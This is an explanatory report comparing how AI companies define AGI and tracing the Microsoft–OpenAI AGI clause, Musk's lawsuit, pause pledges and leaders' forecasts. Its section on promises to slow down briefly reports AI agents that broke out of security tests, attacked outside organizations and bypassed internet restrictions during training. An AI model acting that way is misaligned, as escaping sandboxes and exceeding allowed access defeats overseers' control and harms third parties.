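Legg gives the two ideas separate names. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Minimal AGI is close to his earlier definition of AGI on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive things "people can typically do, possibly more".

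What Hassabis calls AGI is roughly what Legg calls full AGI. They may therefore agree about what machines will be able to do in a given year and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, so any date from either of them needs to be given with his definition.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei gave his definition in October 2024 in an essay called *Machines of Loving Grace*. He said there that he disliked the term AGI, which he found imprecise and burdened with "sci-fi baggage and hype". His alternative, "powerful AI", is a model, probably similar in form to current LLMs, with the following properties:

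- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult software from scratch.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, such as text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable people.
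- It can go away and work on a task for hours, days or weeks, as a good employee would, and ask for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

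Amodei summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition is more specific than OpenAI's, and some of it is easy to check. Anyone with access could give a model a three-week project, or count how many copies a company can run. Comparing a model with a Nobel Prize winner is harder, because there is no Nobel Prize for programming or mathematics, and the prizes that do exist are not awarded for test results. In practice, the evidence would have to be work that experts in many fields judged better than that of their best colleagues.

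The last two properties are unusual because they depend on hardware and cost as well as intelligence. A model as intelligent as Amodei describes would not meet the definition if it were so expensive that its owner could run only a thousand copies.

In scale at least, what Anthropic calls "powerful AI" is also closer to what DeepMind calls superintelligence than to what it calls AGI. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for superintelligence at a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem, and suggest that the system should need perhaps a tenth of the time. Fifty thousand such experts would do 500,000 years of work. A million copies of Amodei's system, running at ten times human speed, would do twenty times as much, or ten million years of work, in one calendar year. More labor does not guarantee better results,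 since the copies might coordinate badly or have to wait for experiments, and powerful AI does not have to excel in virtually every field.

The definition has loosened slightly in use. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic wrote of "matching or exceeding" Nobel Prize winners, whereas the essay required the system to be smarter than they are. At Davos, the moderator reminded Amodei that he had predicted a model able to do "everything a human could do" at Nobel level across many fields. Taken literally, that includes physical work, which the essay's definition leaves out. Amodei answered her question about the date and did not object to the wording.

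### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese companies

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told The Verge that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of general intelligence and that he cared about breadth. In July 2025 he told investors that Meta defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Taken literally, that definition is at least as demanding as Level 5 on DeepMind's grid. But his public letter on "personal superintelligence" that month was mostly about who would control the technology and what they would use it for. He imagined everyone having an assistant that helped them pursue their own goals, create things and be better friends. An assistant could do much of that without surpassing anyone in every way, and he gave no test for whether Meta had succeeded.

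Microsoft's definition is more unusual because it limits what the system should be able to do. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman described "humanist superintelligence" as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wanted systems aimed at particular problems, often within one domain such as medicine, and explicitly rejected unbounded systems with a high degree of autonomy. A program that diagnosed diseases better than every doctor could qualify, but it would be far too narrow to count as AGI. The definition also requires the system to serve human interests, so an unsafe system could fail to qualify however capable it was.

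Suleyman had earlier preferred a test of business ability. Morris and colleagues describe his "Modern Turing Test", in which an AI gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. The test is clear and requires planning, but luck and a willingness to break rules would also help an AI pass. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed the 10% growth test on METR's list.

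Elon Musk usually defines AGI as AI that is "smarter than the smartest human", as he put it in an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen. This could mean beating the smartest person at one task, as Deep Blue did at chess in 1997, or beating every specialist in their own field. Musk presumably means something closer to the second, which would make his AGI the same as DeepMind's superintelligence, Level 5 on its grid. He treats AI smarter than all humans combined as a further stage.

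In February 2025 Eddie Wu of Alibaba told investors that AGI could influence or even replace the mental and physical work whose wages make up about half of world GDP. That September he said the aim of AGI was to free people from 80% of their daily work, and that superintelligence would improve itself. The 80% figure looks like a test for AGI, but Wu did not say whether it refers to hours, tasks or wages, which can give very different results, as the example of 100 workers showed.

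DeepSeek has published the least about what it means by AGI. It says it wants to "unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity", but gives no threshold for reaching it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that mathematics and code were natural testing grounds for AGI, because a machine can check the answers and learn by itself. He was describing a route to AGI, and a system might do very well at mathematics and code without being general.

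### One system under every definition

Consider a hypothetical system that is better than 99% of professionals at coding and mathematics and has proved a new theorem. In most other desk work it is about as good as the median professional. It can work alone for several days. It uses the instructions and files it gets for a task but retains nothing afterwards, so it is no better after three months in a job than on its first day. It has never proposed a scientific theory.

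This system meets the definition in *From AGI to ASI*, taken literally, because a system can reach median performance on *most* cognitive tasks and still be seriously weak at learning. It falls short on DeepMind's cognitive profile, which treats learning as a separate faculty. Two DeepMind papers from the same year therefore give opposite results. Whether the system reaches Level 2 is less certain, because Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality but leave open whether a system must always pass such tasks.

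The system's developer might change the result with a workaround, such as a program that keeps notes on each task and supplies them at the start of the next one. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, so they would presumably count it as learning if the notes helped the system improve over three months.

The system fails Anthropic's definition because it is only average at biology, engineering and writing. Its inability to learn does not disqualify it, since Amodei's list does not mention learning. If those skills rose to Nobel level and its owner could run enough fast copies, it would count as powerful AI even though it still started every job as a newcomer. It would still fail Legg's standard for minimal AGI, because most people can learn a job by doing it and the system cannot.

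The last column of the table gives the result for the original system, without notes or extra skills.

| Definition | Compared with whom | Which tasks | Physical work | Autonomy | New discovery | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | People, not specified | Most economically valuable work | Not excluded | Required | Not required | Probably not: it only ties with people at most desk work |
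| DeepMind, Level 2 | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks, including learning | Not required | Not required | Not required | Probably not |
| DeepMind, Level 4 | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Not required | Not required | Not stated | No |
| DeepMind, *From AGI to ASI* | Median person | Most cognitive tasks | Not required | Not stated | Not required | Yes, taken literally |
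| DeepMind, above the median in all ten faculties | Adults with a high-school education | Tests of each faculty | Only some control of movement | Not required | Not required | No |
| Hassabis | The human mind at its best | All cognitive tasks, consistently | Not required | Not stated | Required | No |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Most people | Typical cognitive tasks | Not required | An agent, degree not stated | Not required | No |
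| Anthropic, powerful AI | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields and remote work | Only by controlling equipment | Required, for up to weeks | Required | No |
| Meta, superintelligence | Everyone | "Every way" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Microsoft, humanist superintelligence | Not specified | Often one domain | Not stated | Deliberately limited | Not stated | Possibly, in mathematics |
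| Musk | The smartest human | Not specified | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Alibaba | People, not specified | 80% of daily work | Seems to be included | Not stated | Not required | Unclear: 80% of what? |
| DeepSeek | Not specified | Not specified | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No test to apply |

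## What was made to depend on AGI

From 2019, OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft under which Microsoft would lose valuable rights when AGI arrived. OpenAI had also promised to help a competitor that came close to AGI first, and Elon Musk later asked a court to rule that OpenAI had already built it. A vague definition does little harm in a mission statement, but all of these required somebody to decide whether AGI existed or was near.

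### The clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of money for computing power, but that building a product to raise it would change its focus. It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The license excluded AGI so that no single profit-seeking company would automatically control it.

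The two companies later revised the arrangement several times. Under every version before the last, OpenAI stood to gain and Microsoft stood to lose if AGI was found to exist.

| From | Who decided | Test | Effect of a finding of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Nearly the Charter definition | Microsoft loses access to new technology |
| 2023 (reported) | The board, by a method Microsoft approves | Ability to earn about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's exclusive rights end |
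| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Not published | Exclusive rights, revenue payments and research rights end |
| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as payments are concerned | None | Payments continue regardless |

The 2019 contract was secret until it became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. A short news item, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), quotes the contract's definition of AGI. The wording is almost identical to the Charter's, but it refers to "a highly autonomous system" rather than to "systems". This difference could have mattered, because a set of specialized programs that together did most paid work might meet the Charter's definition but not the contract's.

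OpenAI's public announcement of the deal had described a more capable AGI, one that would master more fields than any one person could, each to the level of a world expert, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". A system that did most office jobs slightly better than the people in them would satisfy the contract but not this description.

Microsoft and Musk had opposite worries about letting OpenAI's board decide when AGI had been reached. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft feared OpenAI would declare AGI too early, which could end or change Microsoft's rights. In the *Complaint* (2024) that began his first lawsuit, Musk predicted that the board would never declare it, because Microsoft had so much to lose.

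Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, though it had no seat on the board. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's case and found that the 2019 deal let Microsoft veto major decisions, including changes to OpenAI's structure. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, who returned within days with a new board. Text messages show Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, vetting candidates for that board and rejecting some. Microsoft therefore had a say in who would decide whether its own rights should end. This supports part of Musk's allegation, but he had selected the documents to help his case, and they do not show that anyone discussed AGI when choosing the directors.

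### The $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023. The contract then gained a second test, called "Sufficient AGI", which the technology news site The Information made public. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the site's report that OpenAI's systems would need "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

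The amount came from OpenAI's structure at the time, which capped the profits investors could receive. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* gives Microsoft's part as $92 billion. The test was in effect whether OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay its early investors everything they were owed. That is a sensible condition for ending an investor's privileges, but it doesn't measure intelligence well.

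A chatbot with 100 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month would bring in $24 billion a year. If a quarter of that were profit, it would earn $100 billion in just under 17 years, even if it couldn't do anyone's job. Unless the contract set a time limit, a good but ordinary product could therefore meet the profit threshold. Competition could also keep a true AGI from meeting it, if several competitors had one too and drove the price down.

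The AI only had to be capable of earning the money, so the board would have had to rely on a forecast. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, as The Decoder noted in an earlier article. The forecast would have depended almost entirely on assumptions about future prices and costs. Microsoft's right to approve the method therefore nearly gave it the power to block the result.

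The reports also differ on what Microsoft would have lost. The earlier article cites a source who said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. The later one describes a clause that would cut off Microsoft's access. Perhaps Microsoft would have kept ordinary access and lost only its exclusive rights, but the 2019 wording does not establish what the companies agreed in 2023.

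By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm and needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft used the opportunity to try to remove the AGI clause. Altman reportedly suggested that AGI was within sight, while Nadella dismissed such talk as hype. Each man's view suited his company, which is a reason to discount both, though both men may have been sincere. One compromise they discussed was to replace AGI in the contract with artificial superintelligence, which would have raised the threshold without making it clearer.

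### From an expert panel to no test at all

OpenAI and Microsoft reached a new agreement on October 28, 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). This addressed Microsoft's problem, because the panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early. Under the published terms, though, the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it could not prevent the late declaration that concerned Musk.

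A verified declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to sell access to OpenAI's models. It would also have ended Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was due to expire by 2030 anyway. But Microsoft would have kept its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI.

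OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were probably the largest thing that still depended on AGI. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. Its 2025 revenue was more than $20 billion, so a year of payments at that level would be over $4 billion. Under the agreement, the revenue share would end once the panel verified AGI, though the agreement also spread the payments over a longer period.

A declaration of AGI would also have benefited Microsoft. The new agreement let the company pursue AGI by itself, which the previous contract had reportedly forbidden until 2030. But if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, it had to stay within limits on computing power. The announcement described these limits as far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time, so lifting them would have helped Microsoft only a little.

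Neither company named the panel's members or published its criteria. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* also reports that Altman and Nadella gave no shared definition or timeline when they discussed the deal on a podcast. Even an independent panel depends on the instructions the companies give it. If those instructions only repeated the 2019 definition, the members would have had to fill its gaps themselves.

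In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved had not changed. The statement did not give the definition.

The terms lasted two more months, until April 27, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. The percentage would stay the same, but the total would be capped, and the payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

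The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concluded that the phrase about technology progress meant the end of the AGI clause, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. For payments, that is the only natural reading, and no exclusive rights remained for a declaration of AGI to end. The only remaining uncertainty is whether Microsoft's access to research methods still depends on the panel's decision, as it did under the October terms, because the April announcement covers only models and products.

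Whether OpenAI gained or lost by the change depends partly on when AGI arrives. If the panel would have verified AGI in 2028, OpenAI gave up a chance to end the revenue share two years early, but if verification would have come in 2035, it avoided up to five more years of payments. The deal is only weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders do not expect AGI before 2030, because they had other reasons to accept it. It let OpenAI use other clouds and capped what the company owed, and they may have doubted that any declaration of AGI would survive a dispute with Microsoft.

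### The promise to help a competitor

OpenAI's Charter still contains the promise to stop competing with another project and start assisting it. The promise would typically apply when that project has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI wrote in the same passage that it feared the last stage of development would become a race without enough time for safety precautions.

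Some company leaders' forecasts come close to meeting that trigger. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that powerful AI, which is in most respects harder to build than AGI as the Charter defines it, could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. But that wording doesn't state a better-than-even chance. Shane Legg gives a 50% chance by 2028, which is exactly even, and his estimate is for "minimal AGI", which need not outperform people at their jobs. OpenAI's own target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is irrelevant because the promise is about somebody else's project.

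The Charter does not specify whose estimate counts. Presumably it is OpenAI's, which means that a competitor's confidence would not be enough.

The other conditions are harder to apply than the percentage. The project must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and it must come close to AGI before OpenAI does. Suppose OpenAI gives Anthropic a 60% chance of success within two years and itself a 70% chance. Anthropic meets the numerical condition, but OpenAI can say that it expects to get there first. When several companies are nearly level, each can say the same. The promise works best when one careful lab is far ahead, but then the others would have little chance of winning anyway.

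OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google in autumn 2026. That would break the promise only if OpenAI believed one of them was ahead, close to AGI and sufficiently careful. The two-year trigger is only an example, because the Charter introduces it with "might be", and the Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". An outsider therefore has almost no way to show that OpenAI should have acted on the promise.

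### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk filed his first lawsuit against OpenAI in a California court in February 2024. He argued that its founders had agreed to develop AGI as a nonprofit, for everyone's benefit, and had broken the agreement by keeping GPT-4 secret and licensing it to Microsoft. He also claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI, which would put it outside Microsoft's license because the license covered only pre-AGI technology.

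Musk's evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on a bar exam and in the 99th on a test of verbal reasoning, and got 77% on an exam for wine stewards. He also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

This is a weak case under the Charter's definition. Passing a bar exam does not show that a system can practice law, let alone do most other jobs without help, and the researchers' own phrase includes the word "incomplete". Musk's objection to how the contract worked was stronger, because even if GPT-4 had been AGI, only OpenAI's board could have declared it so.

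He withdrew the suit one day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. In August 2024 Musk (2024) sued again, this time in federal court. In the last of his 15 claims, which HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* reproduces, he asked for a ruling that GPT-4, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other next-generation language models "constitute AGI" and that Microsoft had no license to them. To grant it, a judge would have had to turn the definition of AGI into a usable test, which neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had done in public.

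In the spring 2026 trial of *Musk v. OpenAI*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and that they had to consider whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, meaning an obligation to use donated money for its stated purpose. The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* reports that she barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. The term came up constantly because it is part of OpenAI's mission, but the jury did not have to define it.

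On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. That ended the case, so jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission either, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Musk's first complaint had dated the breach to 2023, the year GPT-4 was released. The jury found that any harm to him came before the cutoff dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 for the three claims it considered, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

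The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it. According to Fortune (2026), she said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict was based on timing, a successful appeal would probably lead to a decision on the charity claims, not on whether any model is AGI.

### Promises to slow down

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This was its main promise to stop, and it did not depend on AGI. The company replaced the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

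The new condition is almost the reverse of OpenAI's promise. If a careful rival is ahead, the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing, whereas Anthropic may now continue because it is not ahead. A reasonable argument for Anthropic's position is that a lone pause might only hand the lead to a less careful company. But if every company adopted the same condition, at most one would have to pause at any time, because only one can have a significant lead over all the others. If the leaders were close together, none would have to pause.

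In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and getting countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for others.

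Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators could tell outsiders more about what the companies are building, but admitting them does not in itself slow development. Coordination would slow it, but competitors would have to agree. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its models, which suggests he would leave such choices to each company.

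The companies did pause some work in 2026, but in response to specific incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real organizations during tests, halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

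A broader pause came about two weeks after Amodei's essay. On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, OpenAI was reacting to what its systems had done, which is much easier to establish than whether a system is AGI. It said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition OpenAI itself will judge.

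## The dates given by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Company leaders usually give relative dates for AGI, such as "three to five years away". A leader who repeats that phrase a year later has pushed the forecast back by a year. The tables below therefore convert such phrases into calendar dates, counting from the month the speaker used them. They cover forecasts and targets that were still open on December 4, 2026.

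### OpenAI's forecasts of superintelligence

Altman's longer forecasts are mostly about superintelligence. In September 2024 he wrote in his essay *The Intelligence Age* that it might be possible in "a few thousand days", though it could take longer. That phrase could mean March 2030 (2,000 days), December 2032 (3,000 days) or mid-2038 (5,000 days).

Four months later Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", as Fortune (2025) reported. The statement did not include a date. Some enthusiasts were already taking hints from OpenAI employees to mean that AGI existed, and Altman told them to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

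On a visit to Berlin in September 2025, Altman told the newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models that could do things people cannot. Headlines presented this as a forecast of superintelligence by 2030, but a system might fit his description without being superintelligent. AlphaFold, for example, could already do something no person can.

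In *Ten years*, OpenAI's anniversary post of December 2025, Sam Altman called it almost certain that the company would build superintelligence within another ten years. He was less confident that it would achieve its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, writing only that "we have a shot to succeed".

At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them. Intellectual capacity has no unit of measurement, and if it means the total amount of thinking, companies could pass that threshold by running enough copies of a mediocre model.

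### The March 2028 target

OpenAI's best-known target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave that date on a livestream on October 28, 2025. Pachocki described a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Altman warned that the company might totally fail to meet the target, and neither man gave a probability.

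Under OpenAI's description, a "larger" project could take a person a month or two years, and the company has not said how often the system must succeed. OpenAI will also judge whether the system meets that description, since only its staff can see how much of its research people still direct.

OpenAI also set an intermediate target, an automated research "intern" by September 2026. It said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached this target, and it kept the March 2028 date. The intern does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and people direct it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. OpenAI has given itself 18 months to get from the intern to a system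 that delivers large projects alone.

On the same livestream, Pachocki also forecast that deep learning systems might be less than a decade away from superintelligence. He meant systems smarter than people at a large number of critical actions, which is a weaker standard than the usual definition of superintelligence.

### The TIME interview

The nearest date still to come is the end of 2026. Altman told TIME for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), published on August 26, that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI before the year ended.

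Summaries of the interview differ on who would do the calling. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) names Altman himself, while eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) names the company. This matters because OpenAI's leaders have expressed different views about AGI. Days after the interview, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Ainauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that on September 3 the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had already reached AGI.

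The word "internal" also makes the forecast hard to check, because OpenAI would not have to release the system or let outsiders test it. Since the April agreement with Microsoft, none of OpenAI's payments depend on whether it has built AGI, so Altman can use the term without much financial consequence.

TIME gave the Charter definition alongside the forecast, but Altman seemed to be thinking of a system that makes discoveries. He expected Astra, then unreleased, to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called this "a very AGI-like thing". In a demonstration for TIME, 16 agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem, worked on the parts and assembled a possible proof. Discovery is not part of the Charter definition, and a system could make an important discovery while still being unable to do most people's jobs.

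In the same article, Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, estimated that the company had covered about 80% of the distance to AGI. Infobae notes that no scale exists for measuring this. Its headline credits the figure to Altman rather than Chen. The figure could also be misread as an 80% chance of success, which Chen did not claim.

The 80% figure also doesn't imply a date. If OpenAI covered 80% of the way between its founding in December 2015 and August 2026, and continued at the same average speed, it would finish in about April 2029. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives August 2027. To finish by the end of 2026, as Altman expected, OpenAI would have to cover the last fifth about eight times as fast as its average since 2015. That is possible if AI is speeding up the research, but the last fifth may also be the hardest.

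### Altman's remarks in the autumn

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Altman said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that he suspected OpenAI could now move only as fast as its work on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend. If he was right, OpenAI's dates for AGI and superintelligence now depend on how quickly that work advances, and nobody, including Altman, has published an estimate of that.

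OpenAI made the condition more formal on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an essay by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI that argues for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The essay concludes that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. This position is much less definite than the "almost certain" Altman had written less than a year earlier.

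The essay suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI says it will publish its progress on this measure. The figures could show whether its models were still improving, though better prediction of text does not necessarily make a model better at a job.

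On December 1, Altman spoke with the head of Amazon's cloud business at its annual conference. *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) takes its title from his description of the past few years. Altman expected progress to accelerate again in 2027. He said that by the end of that year, what people expect AI to do "will just have totally changed" (Business Standard, 2026). That forecast seems very unlikely to fail, since expectations of AI have changed a good deal in most recent years.

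He also said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Taken literally, this means smarter than any person, which would satisfy OpenAI's 2023 description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". But he gave no release date, and he did not repeat his AGI forecast in the remarks Business Standard reported, with 30 days left in the year.

| Said | Speaker and occasion | Claim | Date implied | Probability | What it refers to |
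|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2024 | Altman, essay | "A few thousand days", perhaps longer | About 2030 to 2038 | "Possible" | Superintelligence, not defined |
| Sept. 2025 | Altman, Die Welt | Would be very surprised otherwise | By 2030 | None | Models that do things people cannot |
| Oct. 2025 | Altman and Pachocki, livestream | Target | March 2028 | None | Automated AI researcher |
| Oct. 2025 | Pachocki, livestream | Less than a decade away | By Oct. 2035 | "Possible" | Smarter than people at many critical actions |
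| Dec. 2025 | Altman, anniversary post | Within ten more years | By Dec. 2035 | "Almost certain" | Superintelligence, not defined |
| Feb. 2026 | Altman, Delhi | More intellectual capacity in data centers than outside | End of 2028 | "Could" | No measure given |
| Aug. 2026 | Altman, TIME | Internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | None | His own judgment; TIME gave the Charter definition |
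| Aug. 2026 | Chen, TIME | About 80% of the way | None | None | AGI |
| Dec. 2026 | Altman, Amazon conference | Expectations of AI "totally changed" | End of 2027 | None | Not AGI |

### Anthropic

Amodei has kept to roughly the same calendar dates since 2024, though his wording varies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. At Davos in January 2025 he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The moderator of his next Davos session recalled that, in Paris a few weeks later, he predicted a model at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027.

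These forecasts don't all describe the same system. A model could be better than almost all people at almost all tasks and still be worse than the few thousand leading scientists Amodei uses as the standard for powerful AI. The 2025 Davos forecast is therefore easier to meet than the Paris one, although its date is slightly later.

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic said powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which gives only the earliest plausible date. When it announced the submission, the company dropped that qualification and said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

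At Davos in January 2026, the moderator asked Amodei whether he stood by his prediction of 2026 or 2027. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he replied, "I don't think that's going to turn out to be that far off." He said he could easily see it taking a few years but found it very hard to see it taking longer. This is a softer claim than the one he had made in Paris, since "a few years" from 2026 could mean 2029.

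Amodei also said models might be six to twelve months from doing most, "maybe all", of what software engineers do end to end, which would mean between July 2026 and January 2027. He described this progress as a step toward powerful AI. A model could take over programming without being as capable in biology or writing.

The same month, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He put powerful AI as little as one to two years away, but allowed that it could be considerably further off. Counted from January 2026, one to two years is the same period as the two to three years he gave in January 2025.

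On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he was about 90% confident of getting a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and called one to three years more of a 50/50 hunch. He therefore gave roughly an even chance that powerful AI would still not exist in early 2029, but press reports of his views often give only 2026 or 2027.

In May 2026 Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, gave odds for a different event, an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement. He put the chance at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his numbers give 2028 alone a chance of about 30%, which rises to about 43% if no such system has been built by then (30 of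 the remaining 70 points). They also leave about a 40% chance that it happens after 2028 or never.

Clark's event is narrower than powerful AI. A system that designs and trains a better version of itself would have to be excellent at AI research, but it would not need to be able to write a good novel or run a laboratory. Its successors might soon learn to do these things, which is why people at Anthropic consider the event so important, but that further step is also uncertain.

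In September 2026 Amodei's public remarks turned to the dangers of AI. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) quotes him calling the speed of development a "warning sign that we need to slow down". Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* that he and Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, both thought something terrifying could happen within months. Neither remark gives a date for powerful AI, since a system can be dangerous long before it is a genius in most fields. If the industry slowed down as he asked, his earlier dates for powerful AI should become later.

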